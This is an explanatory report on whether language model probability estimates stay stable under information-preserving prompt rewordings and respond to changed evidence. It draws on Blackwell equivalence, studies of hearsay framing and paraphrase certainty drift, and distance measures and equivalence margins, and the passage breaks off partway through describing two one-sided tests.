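# Robustness of language model probability estimates to prompt rewording and omitted information

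## Probabilities from a language model, and why wording should not change them

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A user can ask one for the probability that a patient has sepsis or that a team will win on Saturday. A probability obtained by prompting a model is called an elicited probability. The same question can usually be worded in many ways, and the probability should stay the same unless the new wording adds or removes information. Leaving out a relevant test result, for example, should usually change it. Robustness research tests whether language models behave this way.

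The question matters because people already use these probabilities. In forecasting, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four leading models give win, draw and loss probabilities for all 104 matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each. In medicine, *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* compares the risk estimates of eight models with a validated risk calculator for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Statisticians use language models to suggest priors for Bayesian analysis. A prior is a statement of what is plausible before the data come in, and it strongly affects the result when data are scarce. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) requests priors for a statistical model of heart disease, along with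 reasons for them. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) prompts a model that does not see the dataset for a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient in a regression. Those numbers go straight into a further calculation, so an accident of wording could affect a published estimate without anyone noticing.

### Prompts, tokens and the next-token distribution

A prompt is the text that the model receives, including instructions, evidence, a question and often a required answer format. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses the whole prompt to compute a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are usually written P(token | context), where the bar means "given". To write an answer, the software draws a token from the distribution, adds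 it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the text before it. Suppose that after a patient's record, a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.50, and after "urgent" it gives "review" a probability of 0.90. The probability of "urgent review" is then 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. (The probability that this is the whole answer also includes a factor for the model stopping there.) This is the probability that the model writes those two words, not the proportion of patients with that record who need urgent review.

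### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a percentage in the prompt, and the model writes a number such as "70%". This is a printed probability, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The method works with any chat service, but the number is generated as text like any other, and Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, notes that it may reflect rounding habits or conventions for following instructions. Printed numbers also cluster on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes computing a finer-grained estimate from the probabilities the model gave to different digits. For example, a printed 95 consists of the tokens "9" and "5", but the model also gave some probability to other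 digits in both places.

Instead of asking the model for a probability, a user with access to the token probabilities can compute the continuation probability, which is the probability that the model assigns to a whole word or phrase as its next output. Openly released models provide all the token probabilities, but commercial services are more restrictive. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) could obtain probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens. The probability of a phrase outside such a list is unknown, and recording it as zero would be a mistake.

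Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of the answer depend on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so this patient cannot wait", the word "urgent" will follow almost with certainty, however open the question was at the start. Using the probability of the reply's first token does not solve this problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that it differs from the probability of the answer line a reasoning model eventually writes.

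The remaining method is to give the model the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. If 60 of 100 replies are "urgent", the frequency is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.05. When the model answers without reasoning first and the sampling settings don't change its distribution, the frequency estimates the continuation probability. When the model reasons first, the frequency averages over the arguments it might have written, which no single set of token probabilities does.

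The three methods often give quite different numbers. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to act as a coin with a stated bias, 100 times for each of 101 biases from 0 to 1. The model was fairly good at judging whether a set of coin flips fitted a stated bias, but its own flips did not fit the bias in the prompt. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the frequency of 1s differed from that probability by about 25 percentage points on average. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes, which adds no information, the average difference fell to about 12 points. The best phrasing varied between models.

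*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in models' predictions of how a human population will answer or behave. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they described it in one reply than when the experimenters sampled them repeatedly, but models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to do better under repeated sampling.

Even a single method can give very different numbers for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied the special case where the probability is about whether the model's own answer is correct. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they held each answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and measured the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of those probabilities, which avoids penalizing long answers. The average score was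 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

The change also made the token score better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which a shift in scale alone would not do. Kim and Kang measured this with AUROC, how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the printed probability's stayed at 0.702. Whether printed or token probabilities look better therefore depends partly on where the experimenter reads the tokens, which may be one reason earlier comparisons disagree.

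### Asking a model versus reading its probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) is a well-known early demonstration of the gap, from linguistics. It compares two ways to get a model's probabilities for the word that follows a fragment such as "The keys to the cabinet". The first is to feed the model the fragment and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The second is to quote the fragment in a question, "What word is most likely to come next?", and compare the probabilities of the same two words as answers. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same distribution both ways.

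Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the plausible ending of a sentence (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), and judging grammar with sentences shown singly or in pairs. Reading a model's probabilities directly gave different results from asking it in a prompt, and was nearly always at least as accurate. The agreement between the two methods weakened as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure when asked does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. They also worried about losing access to the probabilities, with some reason, because two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI withdrew the option of getting arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models.

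These results come from only six models of that generation, tested with three styles of question and no worked examples in the prompts, and later findings partly differ. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models. Asking the models and measuring their sentence probabilities were both accurate, but the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 on grammar, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Models with 70 billion parameters or more did better when asked. Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers predict its own sentence probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, and found no sign that they do.

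Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, then found cases where asking a model is much more accurate than comparing its sentence probabilities. The truth of his test sentences depends on which word is emphasized. For example, if Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, but also gave a book to a friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The larger Gemma 4 models identified the right sentence more reliably when asked to compare the two directly than when judged by their sentence probabilities. Pasternak thinks this is because models rarely write words in capitals or bold without a cue, so any such sentence gets a low probability for stylistic reasons. When he marked emphasis with random symbols instead, accuracy from sentence probabilities dropped proportionally more than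 accuracy from asking, as this explanation predicts. He suggests that the two methods may test different abilities, somewhat as speaking and understanding differ in people.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, just after the end of its answer. When they transplanted that signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the model reported lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. The signal also accounted for variation in reported confidence that the token probabilities did not. So the 2023 finding that a model's stated confidence differs from its token probabilities has held up well, but the idea that token probabilities are generally better has not.

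### Phrases and states

Even if the continuation probabilities are available and accurate, they are probabilities of phrases, and a clinician wants to know about the patient. Here, a state is one of the possible facts that a probability is about, such as "urgent" or "routine", as opposed to the words that express it. Dixon illustrates the difference with invented numbers for a single patient record given to a model in two prompts, one with the evidence first and the other with the question first.

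| Phrase | State it expresses | Evidence first | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent review | urgent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| immediate escalation | urgent | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| routine follow-up | routine | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the evidence-first prompt "urgent review" is the favourite. Under the other prompt it drops to last place, and "immediate escalation" ties with "routine follow-up". A program that kept only the most probable phrase could now send the patient to routine care on a tie-break. But the first two phrases mean the same thing for the purpose of triage, and their probabilities add up to the same total both times:

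0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60.

The wording moved probability between synonyms without changing the probability of the state "urgent", so an experimenter would find a large effect of wording when comparing phrases but none when comparing states.

The grouping has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results, since otherwise one could pick whichever grouping makes the model look stable. It also needs a category for replies that fit no state. In a longer version of the example, "urgent" has probability 0.60, "routine follow-up" 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10 and other replies 0.05. Urgent and routine together have 0.85, so if they are the only states of interest, the share of urgent is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71. Dixon's procedure reports the leftover probability separately, so that a model whose replies mostly fit neither state is not mistaken for a confident one.

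Grouping phrases does not guarantee a stable total. Another rewording might have moved the total for "urgent" from 0.60 to 0.45, which would be a real change in the answer. A stable total can also be wrong. In Dixon's illustration, the model might print 70% for the same patient and put 0.60 on urgent phrases when the true probability is 0.51. Dixon proposes using cases where the truth is known to learn how phrase totals map to true probabilities, and he tested this in an experiment with rewritten and shortened prompts.

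### Stability and responsiveness

A made-up clinic can illustrate what "true probability" means. Of its 1,000 patients, 200 are urgent and 800 are routine. Before we know anything about a particular patient, the probability that the patient is urgent is 0.20. This is the prior. A nurse then takes the patient's temperature. High fever occurs in 60% of urgent patients (120 people) and 10% of routine ones (80 people). Of the 200 patients with high fever, 120 are urgent, so a high fever raises the probability to 0.60. This is the posterior, the probability of a state given the evidence. For a patient without high fever, the posterior is 80 out of 800, or 0.10. An experimenter who builds cases from a stated model like this one can calculate the correct probability for each case exactly and use it as the reference posterior.

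That calculation does not depend on wording. "Temperature 39.8 °C, high fever" and "the patient has a high fever, at 39.8 °C" describe the same 200 people. The first requirement is therefore stability. An elicited probability for a state should stay the same under an information-preserving rewrite, which is a changed prompt that gives the reader the same information about the question. In practice, "the same" has to mean within some margin, because repeated runs of one prompt can differ. The second requirement is responsiveness. When relevant evidence changes, the probability should move in the right direction and by about the right amount. In the clinic example, it should fall from 0.60 to 0.10 if the fever turns out to be absent.

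Stability is worth little by itself. A model that always answers 50% gets a perfect score on every stability test because no rewording can shift its answer, but it also gives 0.50 to both the patient with fever and the patient without. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. A constant 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Still, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 did not significantly beat this baseline on questions from a live forecasting tournament, though later systems with news search and several models combined did much better.

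In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and obtained probabilities of sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The probabilities from the answer tokens were nearly constant, always falling between 0.323 and 0.337 however ill the patient was. Their average AUROC was 0.499, which is no better than chance, and the average for the probabilities the models wrote out was only 0.509.

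On sepsis, though, the token probabilities had a calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records. This is probably because 43% of the patients had sepsis, so estimates that stayed near 33% were not very far off on average. Both models are now old, and Gao and colleagues did not test rewordings, but their result shows that estimates that barely vary can still score reasonably well on a common measure of quality.

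Responsiveness without stability is a less obvious failure. Suppose a model gives 0.60 for a patient with fever and 0.35 for a patient without under one wording, but 0.35 and 0.10 under an equivalent wording. Fever correctly raises the estimate by 0.25 under both wordings, but the change in wording also shifts it by 0.25. A clinician who sees 0.35 cannot tell whether it belongs to a patient with fever in one hospital's template or a patient without fever in another's. A test that varied only the evidence would miss this problem, and a test that varied only the wording would pass a model that always answers 50%. An experiment has to vary both on the same cases so that their effects can be compared.

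## When two prompts carry the same information

People can't always tell whether two prompts carry the same information. Most would accept 39.8 °C and 103.6 °F as the same temperature. Many would also accept "the scan suggests pneumonia" as a paraphrase of "the scan shows pneumonia", although "shows" should leave a doctor more confident. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments gave statistics an exact definition of "the same information".

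### Blackwell equivalence

In Blackwell's theory, an experiment is any procedure that produces a report whose contents depend on an unknown state, such as taking a patient's temperature. Two experiments are equivalent if someone with a report from either one could convert it, without knowing the state, into a report statistically identical to one from the other. They may convert units, delete information or toss coins, but may not examine the patient again.

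In the made-up clinic, 60% of the 200 urgent patients and 10% of the 800 routine ones have a high fever. Suppose one nurse writes only "high fever" or "no high fever", and a colleague writes the same but adds a random ticket number. The two sets of notes are equivalent, because anyone can turn one into the other by deleting the ticket numbers or making up random ones.

Identical sentences can carry different information if they come from sources of different reliability. Suppose a careless nurse writes down the wrong result for one patient in ten, at random. Someone with accurate notes could imitate the careless ones by changing one result in ten at random. The careless notes carry less information because nothing in them shows which results are wrong, so nobody could use them to reconstruct the accurate ones. The careless nurse would write "high fever" for 116 urgent patients and 144 routine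 ones, so the probability that a patient with this note is urgent is 116 / 260, or about 0.45. With an accurate note of "high fever", the probability is 0.60.

Blackwell also showed that equivalent experiments are equally useful for every decision. Someone who makes the best possible use of the reports will do equally well on average with either experiment, no matter how serious each kind of mistake is.

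### Definitions for a single prompt

Blackwell's definition compares procedures across all the reports they might produce. Someone testing a language model usually has one prompt and one rewrite of it, so *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (Dixon, 2026) adds definitions for individual records. The paper is a working manuscript, but these definitions are based on standard statistics.

Realized information equivalence compares how probable each record is under each state. Records A and B are equivalent if

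P(B | state) = a × P(A | state)

for every state, where a is a positive number that does not depend on the state. For example, suppose that a blood test comes back positive for 30% of urgent patients and 5% of routine ones. Both figures are half of those for high fever, so a = 1/2. A positive test picks out 60 urgent patients and 40 routine ones, and the posterior is 0.60, just as it is for fever. The agreement would hold in a clinic with more or fewer urgent patients too, because either finding multiplies the odds of "urgent" by six.

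A positive blood test and a high fever are different facts, equivalent only for judging whether the patient is urgent. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe something for fever would need to know which it was. The two may also stop being equivalent when more evidence comes in. If the record then shows that the patient had just drunk hot tea, the temperature loses most of its value as evidence, while the blood test is unaffected. Dixon makes this point with two market reports that lead to the same probabilities for investors' appetite for risk. One report is optimistic because inflation is falling, and the other because company earnings are improving. News that inflation has unexpectedly risen may weaken the first report's case for optimism much more than the second's.

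Two prompts are therefore equivalent only relative to a specified question, which includes the states, the decisions that depend on them, the time horizon and the rules about sources. A way of changing prompts is information-preserving if, for every prompt in a specified set, the changed prompt is equivalent to the original.

For tests, Dixon proposes a stricter condition called provenance-preserving rendering. The experimenter starts with a structured record of values, units, times, sources and the exact definition of the target. Two texts are renderings of the same record if a fixed procedure can recover the whole record from either one. Fever and the blood test fail this condition because they are different records. An ordinary paraphrase may also fail, because it can drop a unit or a source. The condition is stricter than any single question requires, but a program can check it. Texts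 that pass are equivalent for every question the record bears on, as long as the choice between them does not depend on the patient.

Dixon argues that a similarity score cannot establish that two prompts are equivalent. Such a score can be computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, so a researcher could accept any rewrite whose embedding is close to the original's. In Dixon's example record, "temperature is 39 C; oxygen saturation is falling", swapping the two halves does not change the evidence. Replacing 39 with 37 does change it, and so does putting "not" before "falling", though both edits leave nearly all the words in place. In the clinic example, adding "not" before "a high fever" lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10, while someone could rewrite the whole note in new words and leave it at 0.60.

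Dixon uses the way the experimenter built the prompts to decide whether they carry the same information, and then uses the model's outputs to test whether its probabilities stay the same. Checking that a model gives both prompts the same label is not enough to establish that they carry the same information. A program might label a patient "urgent" at 0.55 and also at 0.95, so records with the same label can differ a great deal as evidence. The check is also circular, because using a model's own answers to decide which prompts are equivalent would exclude the prompts on which it is inconsistent.

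### Hard cases

Whether two words are synonyms depends on the context. Dixon points out that "strong" means different things in "strong earnings" and "strong inflation". "Healthy earnings" means much the same as "strong earnings", but "healthy inflation" sounds moderate and welcome. Medical terms can cause similar problems. "Pyrexia" is just another word for fever, but replacing "high fever" with "raised temperature" would include milder cases and probably lower the chance that the patient is urgent.

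Reordering a list of findings from the same moment doesn't change the information in a prompt, though a model may still give the two orders different probabilities. Reordering does change the information when readers use the order to infer what happened first. "She took the antibiotic. She developed a rash" suggests a drug reaction. With the sentences reversed, the rash looks like the reason for the antibiotic. If every fact has a stated time, the sentences can go in any order.

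A paragraph, a table and JSON (a plain-text format made of labelled fields) can all carry the same record. But a table has a cell for each field, so a blank beside "oxygen saturation" shows that nobody recorded it, which may also be evidence. A paragraph would simply not mention oxygen. Turning a table into prose can also add meaning through the words that join the findings. "Feverish but alert" and "feverish and alert" report the same findings, though "but" suggests that being alert counts against the fever.

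Two prompts that express a number differently carry the same information if the reader can convert each version into the other. A reader can convert 39.8 °C to 103.6 °F and back, but can't recover 39.8 °C from "about 40 °C". Percentages can also lose information. "4 of 10 similar patients were urgent" and "40% of similar patients were urgent" give the same proportion, but only the first shows how small the sample was.

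Emphasis is harder to classify. A program can still recover every field of the record from a prompt with HIGH FEVER in capitals, but whether the prompt is equivalent to the original also depends on how the capitals got there. If the experimenter's software capitalized a finding at random, the capitals carry no information, like the ticket number. But suppose a nurse uses capitals for 80% of the urgent patients with a high fever and only 40% of the routine ones, because she can see who looks ill. The capitals then appear for 96 urgent patients and 32 routine ones, so seeing them raises the probability that a patient is urgent from 0.60 to 0.75.

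The prompt usually doesn't indicate which of these situations applies, and people often use capitals to convey meaning. A shift in the language model's probability is therefore not clearly a mistake. To test emphasis fairly, an experimenter could state in both prompts that any capitals are random.

### The same sentence as fact and as hearsay

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) studied a change of wording that lies on this boundary. One prompt introduces a new piece of information with "Here is something else you learned", and the other introduces the same sentence with "Someone said that".

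The material came from δ-SNLI, a public dataset of scenes from image captions. Each item has a caption, a statement that might be true of the scene, and extra sentences that people wrote to make the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's everyday example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

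Jhang gave models a caption and a statement and asked them to write the probability of the statement as a percentage. Separate calls asked the same question with one strengthening or one weakening sentence added, in each of the two framings. Two small open models that Jhang ran locally, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-2 7B, answered for 240 caption-and-statement pairs. Thirteen other set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered for 120 of the same pairs. The full plan called for 23,400 answers.

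With the "learned" wording, the probability moved in the right direction on average in all 15 set-ups. It was 35 to 57 percentage points higher after a strengthening sentence than after a weakening one in the seven set-ups for which Jhang reports this gap directly. For the other eight, Jhang gives the average movement, which is half the gap, and doubling it gives about 32 to 58 points.

Many of the added sentences had no effect. The two local models gave the same number with and without the added sentence in 16% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence. In the other five of those seven set-ups, the share was 7% to 15%. Jhang suggests that rounding may be responsible, since a small change will not show if a model mostly gives a few round numbers. An estimate that starts at 100% also cannot rise.

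Jhang tried to avoid these problems by asking for five estimates with weights and taking the weighted average. Extreme answers and unchanged answers both became rarer. In Qwen3 8B, the share of strengthening sentences that left the probability unchanged fell from 23% to 5%. But the share that moved it the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%, and the average movement over both types of sentence fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points.

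The framing mattered much less than the direction of the evidence. This table gives the average change in probability, in percentage points, when each model answered with a single number.

| Model | Weakening, "learned" | Weakening, "someone said" | Strengthening, "learned" | Strengthening, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −21.3 | −18.3 | +15.9 | +15.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |
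| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −26.4 | −19.6 | +26.9 | +25.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |

Averaged over both types of sentence, "someone said" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B, Jhang could not establish any reduction. Before the main run, Jhang had chosen 5 points as the smallest difference of interest, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's reduction of 8.9 points was clearly above that after allowing for sampling error. The reductions are averages over many items. When Jhang gave the local models an identical prompt twice, the two answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average, more than the effect of the framing.

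A fact and the same claim attributed to an unnamed person carry different information under Blackwell's definition, because someone who knew the fact could make up the hearsay version, but nobody could recover the fact from the hearsay. A sensible reader should usually change their estimate less after hearsay, so this effect should not count as a failure of stability. We can't tell from this experiment how much less, because δ-SNLI records only the direction in which a sentence should move the estimate.

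Still, a simple discount for unreliable speakers does not explain all the results. It should shrink the effect of both types of sentence, but OLMo-2 discounted only the strengthening ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly the weakening ones. In all seven set-ups in the table, more answers also moved the wrong way after hearsay, with the share rising from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people often say "someone said" when they doubt a claim, or may be reasoning about the conversation instead of the claim. The study did not test either explanation.

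The two framings produced opposite answers on one item about a college football game, where the added sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B gave the item's statement a probability of 80% before the sentence was added, 0% when the claim was presented as something learned, and 100% when it was presented as something someone had said. It would be reasonable to ignore an absurd rumour, which would have left the probability at 80%.

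The study used only one phrase for each framing. "Here is something else you learned" also implies that the sentence after it is true, and no prompt included that sentence without an introduction, so the results cannot show which of the two phrases caused the difference. It is still fairly clear that phrases such as "the patient reports" or "according to the family" are part of the evidence, and that rewritten test prompts should keep them.

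### Making and checking rewrites

An experimenter who has structured records can write one program that produces every version of a prompt and another that checks each version by recovering the record from it. This method works well for measurements but tends to produce stiff text. It is easier to have a language model paraphrase the prompt, but the paraphrase may change the evidence.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Depending on the model, 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, as did 24% to 38% of the radiology ones. Across these paraphrases and two looser tasks, rewriting findings as news and simplifying reports for patients, most models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it. Llama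 3.3 70B was an exception, raising and lowering certainty about equally often on science and lowering it more often on radiology.

In one case, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase dropped "possible" and attributed the space to the disease. If an experimenter tested another model with this paraphrase, that model should raise its probability of lung disease, but the experimenter would wrongly record the change as instability. Because these paraphrasing errors tend toward greater certainty, averaging over more prompts would not necessarily cancel them out.

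The percentages are approximate. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to compare the certainty of the texts in each pair, once in each order, and they counted slight shifts as well as clear ones. They checked its judgments on 240 pairs against those of 129 people. Its judgments matched the consensus better than a typical person's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), but the people agreed only weakly with one another about which text was more certain.

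When Belem and colleagues also asked the models to preserve the original's meaning and certainty and avoid unsupported content, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 51% to 40%, on average over the five models. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removed the bias. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, so an experimenter who needs several rewrites should make each one from the original.

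Someone therefore has to check the paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly strict way to do it. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts about scenes in which a person or animal is at little risk and an object is about to be damaged. The model must say which it would deal with first. The benchmark measures choices rather than probabilities, but the rewriting problem is the same.

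Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards or moral rules. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently judged whether each rewrite had the same meaning as the original, kept the constraints of the task, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. The last requirement is sensible because trivial rewrites would otherwise pass and make every model look stable. Li and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any point. They did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers in the selection. This left 262 of the 285 rewrites, or 92%.

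Li and colleagues also inspected 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes of meaning. This is reassuring, but if the 50 were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

One of the accepted examples they print shows how hard it is to change only one thing. In the original, steady rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on a watercolour painting. The rewrite mentions the painting before the dog, so it tests reordering as well as new words. It also changes "deal with first" to "attend to first", and "attend to" can mean "look after", which suits a dog better than a painting. The change is probably harmless, but if a model's answers shifted slightly between the two prompts, it would be hard to say why.

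None of the four criteria explicitly covers certainty. This may matter little for scenes with plainly stated facts, but it matters for medical records and forecasts, where much of the evidence is hedged. Comparing certainty separately, with each pair judged in both orders as Belem and colleagues did, would catch some of the errors. For a small set of prompts, a person can also check every hedge, negation, number and source.

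## How much movement counts as no change

A model rarely gives exactly the same probabilities for two prompts, even when they carry the same information. Few people would call a model unstable if "urgent" gets 0.80 with one wording and 0.79 with another, but nearly everyone would if the second number were 0.15. To draw a line between these cases, an experimenter needs a measure of the distance between two answers and a limit on how much distance to accept. It also helps to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

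### Measuring the distance between two answers

Suppose that three wordings of one patient's record lead to these probabilities:

| Wording | Urgent | Routine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here P and Q are the two distributions, pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities they give to state i, and Σ means a sum over all the states. The distance is the amount of probability you would have to move between states to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible state in common. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Wordings A and B are 0.01 apart, and wordings A and C are 0.65 apart.

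Kullback–Leibler divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With natural logarithms (ln), the unit is the nat. KL(A ‖ B) is about 0.0004 nats and KL(A ‖ C) is about 1.09. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, and the result is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a state that has some probability under P. Infinite results are a common problem with printed probabilities, because models tend to print round numbers. If a model prints 0% for one wording and 1% for another, the divergence is either 0.010 nats or infinite, depending on which answer comes first in the formula.

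Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

For wordings A and C, the average distribution M assigns 0.475 each to "urgent" and "routine". KL(A ‖ M) is 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.475) + 0.15 × ln(0.15 / 0.475), which is 0.417 − 0.173 = 0.244. KL(C ‖ M) is the same, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.244 nats. For wordings A and B, it is about 0.0001 nats. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

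A move of five percentage points always has a total variation of 0.05, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence is larger near 0% and 100%. The divergence is about 0.0013 nats for a move from 50% to 55%, and about 0.010 nats, eight times as much, for a move from 1% to 6%. The difference reflects how much evidence each move would take. In the made-up clinic, a high fever multiplies the odds of "urgent" by six, which would take a patient from 1% to almost 6%, or from 50% to 86%. Taking a patient from 50% to 55% would only require a finding that multiplies the odds by 1.2.

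The better measure depends on how people will use the probabilities. Among 1,000 similar patients, either five-point move adds 50 expected urgent cases, so a clinic planning its staffing might prefer total variation. A doctor who warns patients about a rare complication would care more that the risk had grown sixfold. Published values are also hard to compare without their formulas. Some are in bits, which equal the value in nats divided by 0.693, and some software returns the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would turn 0.244 into 0.494.

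### Choosing the margin

The equivalence margin is the largest difference that still counts as no meaningful change. It depends on what people do with the probabilities, so it can't be derived from statistics. Those users should choose the margin, or the experimenter should choose it for them and explain the choice.

If the probabilities feed into a decision, the margin can be based on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose the clinic considers missing an urgent patient nine times as bad as an unnecessary urgent review. It should then review everyone whose probability of being urgent is above 0.10, because at 0.10 the two mistakes have equal expected harm (0.10 × 9 = 0.90 × 1). A new wording that moves a patient from 0.30 to 0.20 doesn't change the decision, but a smaller move from 0.12 to 0.08 means that the patient misses a review.

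If 0.12 was the correct probability, skipping the review has an expected loss of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, while doing it has an expected loss of 0.88. The new wording therefore adds a loss equal to 0.20 unnecessary reviews. In this clinic, a shift away from the correct probability adds at most ten times its size to the expected loss, where ten is the sum of the two possible losses, 9 and 1. If the clinic can tolerate an added loss of at most 0.2 reviews per patient, it can set the margin at 0.02.

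An experimenter who doesn't know how people will use the probabilities can base the margin on the noise floor, the difference between repeated runs of the same prompt, on the argument that users already put up with that much variation. However, this makes the test easier for erratic models, because a model whose answers vary by 10 points between identical runs would get a 10-point margin, while a steadier model would get a smaller one. Where possible, it is better to base the margin on the decision the probabilities will inform, and to use the noise floor to check whether a single run could stay within that margin.

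The experimenter should fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick a number that gives the desired conclusion. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether models that grade other models' output change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. They treated a loss of less than two percentage points of agreement as unimportant, but chose that threshold after seeing the first model's results. They disclose this and call the threshold "declared" instead of preregistered.

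### Stable on average or stable in each case

Once a margin is set, the most direct criterion is the share of cases in which the estimate's change stays within it. Dixon reports pass rates of this kind for an experiment with rewritten prompts. The experimenter also has to decide what pass rate is high enough and allow for the number of cases. If 95 of 100 patient records pass, the true pass rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%.

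Another criterion is whether the average shift is inside the margin. The usual method is a pair of significance tests known as two one-sided tests, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug. With a margin of 5 percentage points, it works like this:

1. For each record, subtract the probability under the old wording from the probability under the new one.
2. Calculate the mean of these shifts and its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records.
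3. Test the hypothesis that the true mean shift is −5 points or lower. The test statistic is (mean + 5) / standard error.
4. Test the hypothesis that the true mean shift is +5 points or higher. The test statistic is (5 − mean) / standard error.
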